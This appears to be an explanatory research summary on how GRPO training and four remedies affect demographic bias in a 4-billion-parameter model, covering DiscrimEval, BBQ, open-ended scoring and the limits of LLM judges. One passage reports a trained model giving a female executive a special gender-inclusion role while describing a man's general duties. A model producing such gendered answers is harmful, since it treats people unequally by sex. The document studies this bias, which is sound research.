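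Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful but increased the differences between groups. After 1,000 training steps, it had the largest gap on DiscrimEval (the set of yes/no decisions about people), the lowest accuracy on multiple-choice questions that required equal treatment, and the lowest scores for open-ended answers. The four remedies reached a similar level of general quality, measured by the reward on prompts that mention no one's race or sex.

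The remedies slowed the growth of demographic bias but did not prevent it. With Reward Expectation Matching, for example, the final gap on DiscrimEval was still far larger than the starting model's. That comparison favors the starting model, though, because Demir and colleagues describe it as invariant and unhelpful, somewhat like the classifier that returns "neutral" for every review. The size of the increase may also be unusual, since every prompt in this experiment stated a person's race or sex, and most requests to a chatbot do not.

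Forced-choice tests did not detect some of the worst failures. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, the ordinary GRPO model scored as less biased than the starting model, even though its open-ended answers had become worse on all four measures. Response Matching did well on forced-choice tests but did worse than other methods on open-ended answers. For example, when a model trained with it was asked about the role of a male and a female change management executive, its answer about the man described general leadership duties and added that gender did not matter, while its answer about the woman gave her a special responsibility for gender inclusion.

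The average divergence between the next-token probabilities in this example was only about 0.007, but small differences can add up over a long answer. If two versions had a 1% chance of producing different words at each position, they would have a 95% chance of doing so at least once within 300 words.

Transformed Reward Expectation Matching had the best open-ended scores. Its remaining failures were mostly unrequested comments and disclaimers about the person's race or sex, with fewer differences in the advice itself.

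The researchers also trained on a mixture of invariant, dependent and demographic-free prompts to test whether the model could still use an attribute when it mattered. They applied two of the remedies only to the invariant pairs. With these remedies, the quality of answers to the dependent prompts stayed close to the starting model's, while it fell with ordinary GRPO. But the transformed method was less accurate than ordinary GRPO on multiple-choice questions that called for different treatment, so it may have made the model less sensitive to differences that mattered. The gap on DiscrimEval ended at the same level with or without the remedies.

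These experiments used one base model with 4 billion parameters and one reward model, so it is unclear how far the results apply to larger systems. They also lacked a paraphrase control like the one Yang and colleagues used, although this omission matters less for the DiscrimEval gap because it averages signed differences.

The evidence about open-ended answers comes entirely from three language models used as judges. They gave identical scores to 81% of the starting model's answers to invariant prompts, but most of those scores were near the top of the scale, where agreement by chance is common. After correction for chance, their agreement was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect. Averaging over many answers reduces random errors but not biases that the judges share. Each judge also received only one answer and had to predict how it would have rated the same answer for the other group, so it could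 not detect, for example, that the man's answer to the same question was more detailed.
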